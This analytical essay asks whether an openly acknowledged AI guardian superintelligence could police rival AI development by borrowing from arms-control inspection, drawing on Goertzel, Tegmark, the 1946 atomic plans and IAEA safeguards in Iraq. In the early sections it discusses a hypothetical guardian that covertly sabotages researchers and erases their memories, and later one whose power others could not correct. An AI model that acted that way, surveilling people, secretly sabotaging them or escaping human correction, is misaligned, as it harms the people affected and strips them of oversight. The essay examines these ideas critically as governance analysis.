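# Declared inspection regimes as a model for an openly acknowledged AI guardian

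## The guardian, and what a declared inspection regime is

An AI guardian is a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, whose task is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. The idea comes from writers on the long-term future of AI who doubt that governments can police a technology that puts more destructive power in more hands every year, and wonder whether an AI could do it instead.

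A guardian would have to find out what people are building. It could do this by blanket watching, which is continuous surveillance of people and places in general, or by something closer to arms control inspection. For decades inspectors have checked nuclear material, chemical plants and missiles by asking states to list what they have and then visiting to see whether the list is true, under limits that both sides know beforehand. The question is whether an openly acknowledged guardian could work the same way. People have begun to draft inspection rules for AI, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), though with human inspectors in mind.

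### Two designs for a guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a machine roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would command a large force of robots and connect to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems", both online and in the physical world. Its builders would give it explicit goals and a strong inhibition against changing them. It would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, it would avoid acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. (Goertzel admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary.)

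He argued for building it on the grounds that nobody can halt technology, that individuals need less and less money and skill to do great damage with it, and that human institutions are losing the ability to keep watch. The Nanny would give humanity more time. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that stays in place permanently and prevents the "Singularity", the runaway change he expected from AI much smarter than people, from ever happening.

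The 2011 essay offers surprisingly little argument for surveillance. Some critics thought it would be too hard to build, and Goertzel replied that the technology was advancing quickly anyway, for more ordinary reasons. Others asked how the Nanny would recognise a rival smarter than itself, and he compared it to a bright, friendly person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison may explain how the Nanny would understand what it sees, but it assumes that the Nanny already has access to what it needs to watch.

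In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined something much narrower, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would not stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct. If researchers pursued a forbidden project, it might first spread ideas in favour of human self-determination, then discourage the researchers, then distract them, and sabotage their work only if all that failed.

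Apart from spreading ideas, the gatekeeper can take each of these steps only after it has found the researchers. Tegmark wrote only that it would find them using "the least intrusive and disruptive surveillance technology possible". How much surveillance that means depends on how easily a rival can hide. If a rival AI project needs a warehouse of specialised chips and the electricity of a small town, the gatekeeper could watch some large buildings and leave everyone else alone. If a project could run on a few ordinary computers, the least intrusive technology that still worked might be a sensor in every home. The gatekeeper would be obeying its instructions in both cases, so those instructions set no upper limit on surveillance.

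The two designs also differ in how visible they are. Tegmark's gatekeeper need not be a secret, but its sabotage might go virtually unnoticed. In his example, nanotechnology erases researchers' memories of their progress, so they could hardly complain. Goertzel's Nanny works in the open. Tegmark called it similar to another of his scenarios, a "protector god" that hides so well that many people doubt it exists, "except for the hiding". The Nanny is therefore public and sees everything, while the gatekeeper might see rather little and tell nobody. Neither design is both public and limited in what it watches. Blanket surveillance also does not require a guardian. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's scenarios, lists a surveillance state run by humans that bans certain kinds of AI research.

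### What changes when the guardian is public

An acknowledged guardian is one whose existence, powers and rules are public knowledge. Some kinds of restraint require this openness, but openness alone does not restrain a guardian, as the Nanny shows.

Published rules are the most basic of these. A company can stay well clear of a limit only if it knows what the limit is, such as how many advanced chips it may gather in one place before it needs permission. Drafters of arms treaties spend much of their effort defining such limits. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a research centre in London, describes clear definitions as one of the keys to successful verification, because ambiguities weaken confidence and create opportunities to cheat. The rules can also bind the inspector by fixing where it may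 go, how often, and what it may keep.

An acknowledged guardian can also ask for declarations, which a hidden guardian cannot do without giving itself away. A declaration is the inspected party's own statement of what it has, where it is and what it is for. A false declaration can be an offence in itself, and inspectors can establish that offence without first working out what the undeclared machines were doing.

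Inspected states can also appeal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the standard text it has used since the 1970s, lets a state ask the agency's Board of Governors to consider any question about how its agreement applies. The state may take most unsettled disputes to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. The one large exception is a finding by the Board that inspectors cannot rule out diversion, the transfer of material to weapons.

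Openness helps the innocent in another way. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that inspection lets parties that keep an agreement demonstrate it officially and repeatedly. Nobody can do that for a guardian they have never heard of. It is harder to say whether announced inspection also deters the guilty better than secret inspection does.

This discussion depends on assuming that the guardian has the goals its builders gave it. Tegmark stipulated this, and Goertzel argued that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose objection appears in an Alignment Forum entry, thought that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. The assumption is large, but it is still useful because an inspection regime can fail even when the inspector is perfectly faithful.

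### The parts of a regime, in working order

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are keeping an agreement. It need not involve watching everything. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections are much cheaper and, in their judgement, effective enough. A declared inspection regime is verification of this kind, in which the inspected party lists its relevant sites and materials and inspectors check the list under published limits.

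An agreement could require every state to declare its large data centres, the buildings full of chips on which developers train AI. The 1972 nuclear text shows how each stage of a declared inspection regime can be set out in writing.

An inspection regime starts with a declaration. Under the nuclear agreement, a state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the material the agreement covers within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports changes in the inventory. A declaration for data centres might list each site's address and owner, the number and type of its chips, and their purpose.

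Inspectors then check that opening list to establish a baseline. At this stage, IAEA inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. They give at least a week's notice. Some treaties skip this step and have each side accept the other's opening figures, so an error in the first list can carry over into all the later ones.

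Routine inspections aim to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared items are. Inspectors keep this record using seals, cameras and visits. These inspections are much more limited than Goertzel's worldwide sensors. On a routine visit, inspectors may see only certain agreed points in a facility, plus its records. Each year's routine inspection in a country is capped at one sixth of one inspector's working year for each reactor there. The IAEA must give at least a day's notice for the most sensitive material and a week's notice for most of the rest, although it may make some visits unannounced, choosing them by random sampling.

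A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, on suspicion of a violation. The suspicion may come from a discrepancy in the declared figures or from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring. Because the visit implies an accusation, treaties usually give their governing body a vote on it. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it waits until the body votes in favour, which helps a host that wants to delay.

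Managed access rules also protect the host by letting it hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. It may cover equipment with a shroud, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to designated areas, which the inspectors may pick at random. UNIDIR and VERTIC thought "anytime anywhere" inspection was rarely achieved and not even desirable, and found in 2003 that parties had seldom used challenge inspections. The 1972 nuclear agreement contains only a weaker version of the challenge inspection, called the special inspection. The IAEA must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to any extra access. If they disagree, the question goes to the Board or to arbitrators, unless the Board decides the matter is urgent.

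After an inspection, someone has to separate a clerical slip from a deliberate breach, and a real suspicion from one that a rival government raised for political effect. Under the nuclear text's standard of proof, the Board may act once it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but nobody has to show where the material went. A data-centre agreement on the same pattern could treat a thousand untraceable chips as a violation even if nobody had seen a forbidden AI.

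The last part is the response to a violation. In the nuclear case, the measures escalate from a request to correct the problem, to the loss of technical assistance and membership privileges, to a report to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The inspectors' work ends before this stage, and governments decide what happens next.

### Ten data centres, or eleven

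Suppose a state has eleven data centres but declares only ten. Inspectors visit all ten and find that the addresses and chip counts match the declaration. The declaration is correct, because everything on it is true, but it is not complete, because it omits the eleventh data centre. Inspectors could return to the ten declared sites every week for years without learning that this undeclared site exists.

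An incorrect declaration is easier to detect than an incomplete one. If a state declares all ten of its data centres but reports 10,000 chips at one that holds 15,000, an inspector who counts the chips there will find the error. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the ten declared sites, but checking completeness requires evidence about everywhere else, which creates pressure to return to blanket surveillance.

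Two measures would partly solve this problem. Inspectors can compare the chips they count with manufacturers' sales records. If the records show sales of 110,000 chips to the country and the ten sites together hold only 100,000, the list of sites may be incomplete. But inspectors still wouldn't know where to look for the other 10,000, and smuggled chips would leave no gap in the records. The regime could also require every permitted chip to carry a unique tag that nobody can copy. Any untagged chip found anywhere would then be a violation, and inspectors could work from samples.

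The IAEA's results give an idea of how much harder completeness is to verify. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) dealt separately with the diversion of declared material and with undeclared production or processing. Of the 136 states that had given inspectors the most access, by accepting an additional protocol as well as the standard agreement, the agency found no indication of either in 74. For the other 62, Nuclear Engineering International reported, it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. A state with an eleventh data centre to hide has little reason to co-operate, and without a high level of co-operation, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors cannot deal effectively with the completeness problem.

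### How a regime fails

A regime can miss an undeclared site. It can leak what its inspectors learn. Or it can detect a violation after which nothing follows.

A declared inspection regime can miss an undeclared site, such as an eleventh data centre when only ten were declared. The best-known real case is Iraq, whose covert nuclear weapons programme the IAEA uncovered only in 1991, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). How much a miss matters depends on what can happen at the missed site. UNIDIR and VERTIC held that a regime needs only a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. That standard is sensible for missiles, since a few hidden ones seldom overturn the balance between two large arsenals. It fits a guardian's task less well, because one hidden site that produces a rival superintelligence could cause the entire harm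 the guardian is meant to prevent, and there might be little time to respond.

Inspections can leak secrets because anyone who walks through a factory looking for one thing also sees others. A visit to an innocent chemical plant yields mostly commercial information. The IAEA must therefore protect industrial secrets and may publish almost nothing about a particular state without its consent. Sometimes the equipment can limit what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister, but only with a machine set to a resolution that identified the type of missile without revealing its design. In AI, a leak could cost a firm money, and it could also spread the danger that the inspections were meant to contain. An inspector's notes on how a laboratory trains its best models might be what another group needs to start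 a rival AI project.

Better detection cannot solve the problem of violations that go unanswered. UNIDIR and VERTIC state that verification is no substitute for enforcement and can do little to deter a party that does not mind getting caught. In 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the matter to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

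## The 1946 atomic plan: why inspection alone was rejected

The most detailed of the early American plans for controlling atomic energy came from five consultants, who began by looking for a workable inspection regime in which states ran their own plants and inspectors checked them. They gave up on it within two months. The US Secretary of State had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson in January 1946 to prepare for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the committee handed the work to the consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

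In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, commonly known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspection and similar police methods offered no prospect of security. They still considered inspection vital, but objected to relying on it while nations were otherwise free to run their atomic industries as they liked.

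### Why inspectors would fail

A uranium mine, a plant that concentrates uranium and a reactor can each serve either a power station or a bomb, and most of the work is the same for both. If a treaty lets states run such plants for peaceful purposes, finding one does not show a violation, so an inspector has to establish what the owner intends to do with the product. A reactor built for heat and power also makes plutonium, and the consultants thought no system of inspection could give reasonable security against its diversion to bombs.

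Because most of the work needed to make a weapon is lawful, inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine onwards and every route between them. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one type of factory for concentrating uranium, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would check people as well as instruments, and would need to know where scientists, and probably even students, worked.

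Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers. The American separation plants of 1946 were conspicuous because they were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but Barnard and colleagues pointed out that no law of nature required plants to be like this. Somebody might invent a smaller process, and inspectors who had never heard of it would not know what to look for. An agency that only policed would do no research, so it would fall behind the people it was policing. It would not attract good engineers either, and Barnard and colleagues compared its likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads.

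The Acheson-Lilienthal report put even more weight on rivalry between states. A state that lawfully accumulated uranium and reactors would be getting closer to a bomb without breaking any rule, and its neighbours' suspicion would give them a reason to begin secret work. Meanwhile, inspectors would be questioning citizens of every rank about their country's good faith, amid accusations of bribery, obstruction and threats. The rivalry would destroy the co-operation that inspection depended on.

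Some of this was too pessimistic. States later built a system of nuclear safeguards on inspection, as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and found people willing to work as inspectors. The point about identical plants is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's temperament.

### An authority that owns the dangerous work

The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone would study atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, with minimal inspection. That included medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and some power stations running on fuel leased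 from the Authority.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, making it fissionable in sufficient quantity and quality, or turning it into a weapon. An activity counted as safe if, with a little supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended.

This division changes what an inspector has to prove. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful use, the inspector must show that a mine's product is being diverted, but if only the Authority may mine, any other mine is itself a violation. Barnard and colleagues called opening such a mine a "red light", and they treated reactor construction by anyone but the Authority the same way, whatever its stated purpose. They argued that it is much easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all than to show that a lawful one is breaking its terms.

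Ownership would also give the Authority choices that an inspector, who has to take a plant as the owner built it, doesn't have. The Authority could design plants so that theft would be easy to notice, choose a separation process because it was easy to audit, or leave a deposit in the ground because nobody could keep proper accounts of it.

Ownership mostly addresses what happens at known sites. It makes an undeclared site damning once somebody has found it, but it doesn't help anyone find it. To detect hidden plants, the consultants relied on the peculiarities of uranium. Nobody could make atomic explosives without it, and rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, so surveyors could concentrate on limited areas. The consultants also thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large and unusual for a state to conceal. If the Authority suspected a place it had no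 right to enter, it might put its evidence before a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to admit inspectors. This was an early and cautious version of a challenge inspection, since the inspectors had to wait for a ruling.

The boundary between safe and dangerous work was less reliable than the consultants believed. They counted some power reactors as safe because the fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it unusable in bombs but still usable for power. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is not technically possible. A whole class of national power stations would have received licences because of this mistake. The consultants expected the boundary to move and made the Authority responsible for redrawing it, but they did not say how it would take back an activity that nations had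 already been allowed to start. A country that got much of its electricity from such reactors would presumably object.

Another acknowledged weakness was that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. The plan therefore called for spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants of their own.

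### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and added punishment. It listed running a dangerous project without a licence as an offence alongside possessing a bomb, which put into legal terms the idea that unauthorised activity is itself the violation. Baruch also insisted that no state could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

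Baruch may also have weakened the rule he was trying to enforce. He let the form of control over mines vary from place to place, and Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as shifting mining and refining to private industry. If private companies may mine uranium, finding a mine no longer proves a violation by itself. Someone has to check the mine's licence and track its output, which the consultants had hoped to avoid.

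The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. States would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay. Gromyko saw little value in inspection at this stage, and in July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed committee that no inspection could guarantee peace.

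The Soviet Union then became more willing to accept inspection. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet position seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies in November. In February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko accepted that an inspection body could take some of its decisions by majority vote, as long as sanctions remained subject to the veto.

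He did not accept international ownership. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of a later speech, records his objection that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. That fairly describes what the Authority would have done, at least within the atomic industry. The consultants argued that the alternative was an arms race.

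The two sides also disagreed about who should give up what first. Under the American plan, the Authority's earliest task was to survey and take control of raw materials everywhere, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. The Soviet Union would thus have revealed its resources while the Americans still had their weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States gave up so little early on that it could abandon the process partway without losing much. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would eliminate the bombs within months and work out detailed controls later.

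Each government had an argument for its own order of steps. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that a full system of control would take a long time to devise and that a ban should not wait for it. The American delegate replied by quoting the commission's finding that peaceful and military production are inseparable until a very late stage, so a ban alone could not protect the states that kept it. That finding, which repeated the consultants' first premise, is a good reason for having controls, but it does not explain why the side without bombs should open up first.

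Barnard and colleagues saw that the schedule might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but they left it to the negotiators because they thought it would not affect how well the finished system worked. They also promised American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, which would not have reassured the Soviet government.

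On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The commission stopped functioning in 1949, after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power.

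A better schedule would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American administration had lost any hope it had by mid-1946 and went on negotiating for propaganda. Nobody tried international ownership, so the episode is poor evidence on whether it would have caught cheats. It does illustrate how hard it is to get rivals to hand over a technology that each fears the other will keep.

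### A guardian that inspects and a guardian that owns

An AI guardian could follow either model. It could let companies and governments keep developing the most capable AI systems and inspect those developers to check that none builds anything forbidden. Or it could be the only party allowed to develop such systems or license others to do so, an approach that some draft rules for AI partly adopt.

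The consultants' first premise also applies to a guardian that only inspects. The chips that train a permitted model this month can train a forbidden one next month, and the building looks the same from outside. The guardian would have to know what each large training run was for, or what it was likely to produce. A guardian with exclusive rights could treat any large run outside its own data centres and those of its licensees as a violation. If it found 10,000 chips in an unlicensed building, it could shut the building down without first showing that anyone was building a rival AI. Because there is so little time to respond once a rival exists, this may be the largest benefit of ownership.

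The guardian would still have to find the building, and AI has no exact equivalent of uranium. The closest is advanced chips. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that it is already in use across the economy, and that the nuclear supply chain seems easier to control without disrupting industry. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an international monopoly on it would have put hardly anyone out of business, whereas a monopoly on advanced chips would affect hospitals, banks and film studios.

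Forbidding only certain training runs, and not the chips themselves, is much less intrusive, but it brings back the old difficulty. Owning the chips is then lawful, so the guardian has to find out what people are doing with them. The more innocent activity the rules permit, the less the guardian can conclude from what it finds. Licensing has a milder form of the same problem. A laboratory can do unlicensed work on its licensed machines, so inspections have to continue.

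Exclusive rights would also concentrate a lot of power. The 1946 Authority would have drawn its staff from many nations and answered to a body such as the Security Council. The consultants wanted as much research as possible to stay outside the Authority, partly so that security would not restrict freedom too much. A government could always have seized the plants on its own soil. The consultants regarded this as a danger to plan for, but it would also have limited what the Authority could impose.

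A guardian probably could not offer the same balance. If one guardian ran data centres in thirty countries, a government that seized the local one would get the chips but no superintelligence to match the guardian's. If every country received its own copy, each would hold the kind of system the arrangement was meant to keep from rivals. The guardian would also decide where to draw the line between safe and dangerous work, and after some years as the only party working at the frontier, it might be the only one competent to judge. Even a guardian that faithfully pursued its goals could draw that line in the wrong place, and few people outside would know enough to correct it.

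One of the consultants' reasons for ownership would matter less for an AI guardian. They wanted the Authority to do its own research because inspectors who did none would fall behind, but a superintelligent guardian might keep up without a monopoly. The case for exclusive rights would then rest mainly on rivalry between nations and the difficulty of telling lawful work from unlawful work.

Rivalry would begin before the guardian existed, because whoever was about to build it would be in roughly the position of the United States in 1946, already ahead and asking everyone else to stop. An inspecting guardian would require the others to open their laboratories, but one with exclusive rights would require them to close their frontier projects and let their teams disperse, which would be much harder to reverse if the builder later changed its mind.

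## Nuclear safeguards and the programme Iraq hid, to 1991

Governments eventually built the kind of system that the American consultants of 1946 had rejected, in which nations run their own nuclear plants and inspectors check them. The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such a body. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the agency's Board then set up a committee to negotiate what the inspections would involve. The committee produced the standard text of 1972, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Specialists call an agreement based on it a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

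A safeguards agreement is called "comprehensive" because the state promises to place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under inspection. Routine inspections covered much less, mostly checking whether the material a state had declared was still there and still in peaceful use. Iraq accepted such an agreement and then built a weapons programme in buildings next to the ones being inspected.

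### How inspectors audit nuclear material

The method works much like a bank audit. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check those accounts against their own measurements. The IAEA's 1972 text calls this material accountancy and treats seals and cameras as an important supplement.

Before any nuclear material enters a new plant, the state describes the plant's layout, its capacity and the route the material will take through it. Inspectors may visit to check the description. The agency then divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones drawn so that whatever crosses their boundaries can be measured. If a step in the process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a separate zone around it, and inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

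The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state reports these changes to the IAEA each month. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring everything present. Inspectors come at about the same time to compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to identify what is inside a drum without opening it. They send some samples to the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, for chemical analysis. They also check the pools where reactors keep used fuel, looking for the faint blue glow that the fuel produces and a dummy would not.

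Between visits, seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can usually rely on the previous measurement. This matters because an operator who wants to steal material can hide the loss in several ways. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

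### How much is enough for a bomb

To judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that could explode.

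The agency also has to detect missing material in time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the agency's timeliness goals as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials inside used fuel, and one year for uranium that would need further enrichment. States that have satisfied the agency they have nothing undeclared may get longer intervals.

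The intervals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, but the fit is poor for plutonium metal, where it matters most. According to the glossary, someone who already has the metal could shape it into components in seven to ten days if the workshops are ready and tested. An inspector who meets the one-month goal might therefore discover the theft about three weeks after the parts were finished.

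### Why 80 kilograms can go missing on paper

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out the "material unaccounted for", which is what the books say should be present minus what the operator actually measured:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should end with 600 kg. If the operator measures only 570 kg, then 30 kg is unaccounted for.

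For whole fuel rods or sealed canisters, the answer should be zero, because people can count them. In plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder, the answer is almost never zero, even when everyone is honest, because some plutonium sticks to the equipment, some leaves in the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and an annual inventory cannot rule out a loss of that size.

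The position is worse than that, because the 1% is one standard deviation, the ordinary spread of honest errors. If inspectors accept false alarms in only 5% of years without theft, and the errors follow a bell curve, they must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A theft of 80 kg would then set off the alarm roughly one year in four. A theft of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of detection, the theft would have to reach 263 kg (3.29 × 80), or 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports a similar estimate, 246 kg, that Marvin Miller of MIT made for Japan's large plant at Rokkasho.

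More frequent inventories help, but even with a monthly inventory the same formula gives about 22 kg, almost three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. Operators also dislike stopping a large plant to measure what is in the pipes.

Some discrepancies have lasted for years. At a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel, the unexplained amount had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder was collecting inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a pressure group made the dispute public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that it had brought the figure below 10 kg. At Sellafield in Britain, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel for about eight months before anyone noticed. The fuel contained some 190 kg of plutonium,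 or nearly 24 significant quantities. Lyman credits the plant's accountants with spotting the problem before the safety instruments did.

Besides evading the accountancy, a thief at Rokkasho would have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and radiation detectors. But the arithmetic is a reason not to treat "no diversion detected" as proof that none was diverted, even at plants that inspectors know well.

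### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. It declared two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store, all at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre south of Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited them twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimated that these areas occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. A former safeguards official interviewed for PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, remembered four permitted locations in a "huge place with hundreds of buildings". Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 war, recalled in another PNNL interview that the earlier inspectors were always heavily escorted there.

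The inspectors were following their rules, which confined routine visits to agreed points. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed a reason to doubt Iraq and had only speculation in the press. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blamed the whole international community for assuming that states would keep their promises and that the agency need only check what they declared. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in spreading the blame, but the text of the agreement largely supports his account.

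The rules also directed inspectors' time towards countries that declared a lot. The 1972 text caps inspection effort according to the type of facility and, for many plants, the amount of material in it. A facility with very little material gets at most one routine visit a year. This is a sensible way to guard declared plutonium, but a state with a small declared programme and a large secret one would see few inspectors.

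The consultants of 1946 had wanted an international authority to own uranium mines, but the 1972 text exempts mining and ore processing from safeguards. Accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq was able to extract uranium as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

### What the inspectors had missed

After the war the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections on Iraq, and these uncovered the programme within months. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) puts the programme's cost at $10 billion to $15 billion and its staff at about 20,000. Inspectors found nuclear activities at thirty sites, although Iraq had declared only one. Much of the development work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in a part of the centre that, according to Perricos, safeguards inspectors had never visited.

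Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium. The most advanced effort used calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and some commentators called the Iraqi version obsolete. Thorne disagreed because computers and modern magnets had improved the process and Iraq did not much care what it cost. Barnard and colleagues had worried in 1946 that inspectors would not recognise a new process, but the one Iraq hid was very old.

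The main calutron plant was at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a factory for electrical transformers. On their first visit, inspectors noticed that the site had drawn far more electricity than such a factory would need. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) records that Iraq was starting up the plant and building a similar one at Ash Sharqat, and that it had successfully tested a single centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium by a different method.

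Iraq also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA had not known about. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate works. The agency counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so this was almost 40 significant quantities. By contrast, Iraq had secretly made only six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

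Most of the declared material was still accounted for. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated highly enriched uranium out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the first team where it was and helped to measure it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq's new declaration of April 1991 mostly repeated the nuclear material it had declared before the war and left out much larger secret stocks. An inspector who checked only the items on that list would have found little wrong.

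Even the declared material was at risk. In 1995 Iraq gave details of an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came twice a year, so Iraq could have had months to work before anybody counted the fuel again. More frequent visits could have reduced that risk, but no number of visits to the declared reactors would have revealed Tarmiya.

### The Additional Protocol

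In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, an effort to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some changes under its existing agreements. States had needed to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time they might have nearly finished building it. The agency now asks for information as soon as a state decides to build. Other changes required new legal powers, which were set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540). Each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

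The Protocol requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those that contain no uranium or plutonium. It must also report its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. The PNNL interviewee thought one of the main lessons of Iraq concerned purchases, because the secret programme had needed a tremendous amount of equipment, much of which also had ordinary industrial uses.

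Inspectors also gain what the agency calls complementary access. They can normally go to any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may ask to take environmental samples at other locations in the country, including ones the state has not declared. But under the Protocol, the host can use managed access to protect secrets, and the agency may not mechanically check every line of the wider declaration. Instead, it visits selected places to look for undeclared activity or to resolve a question.

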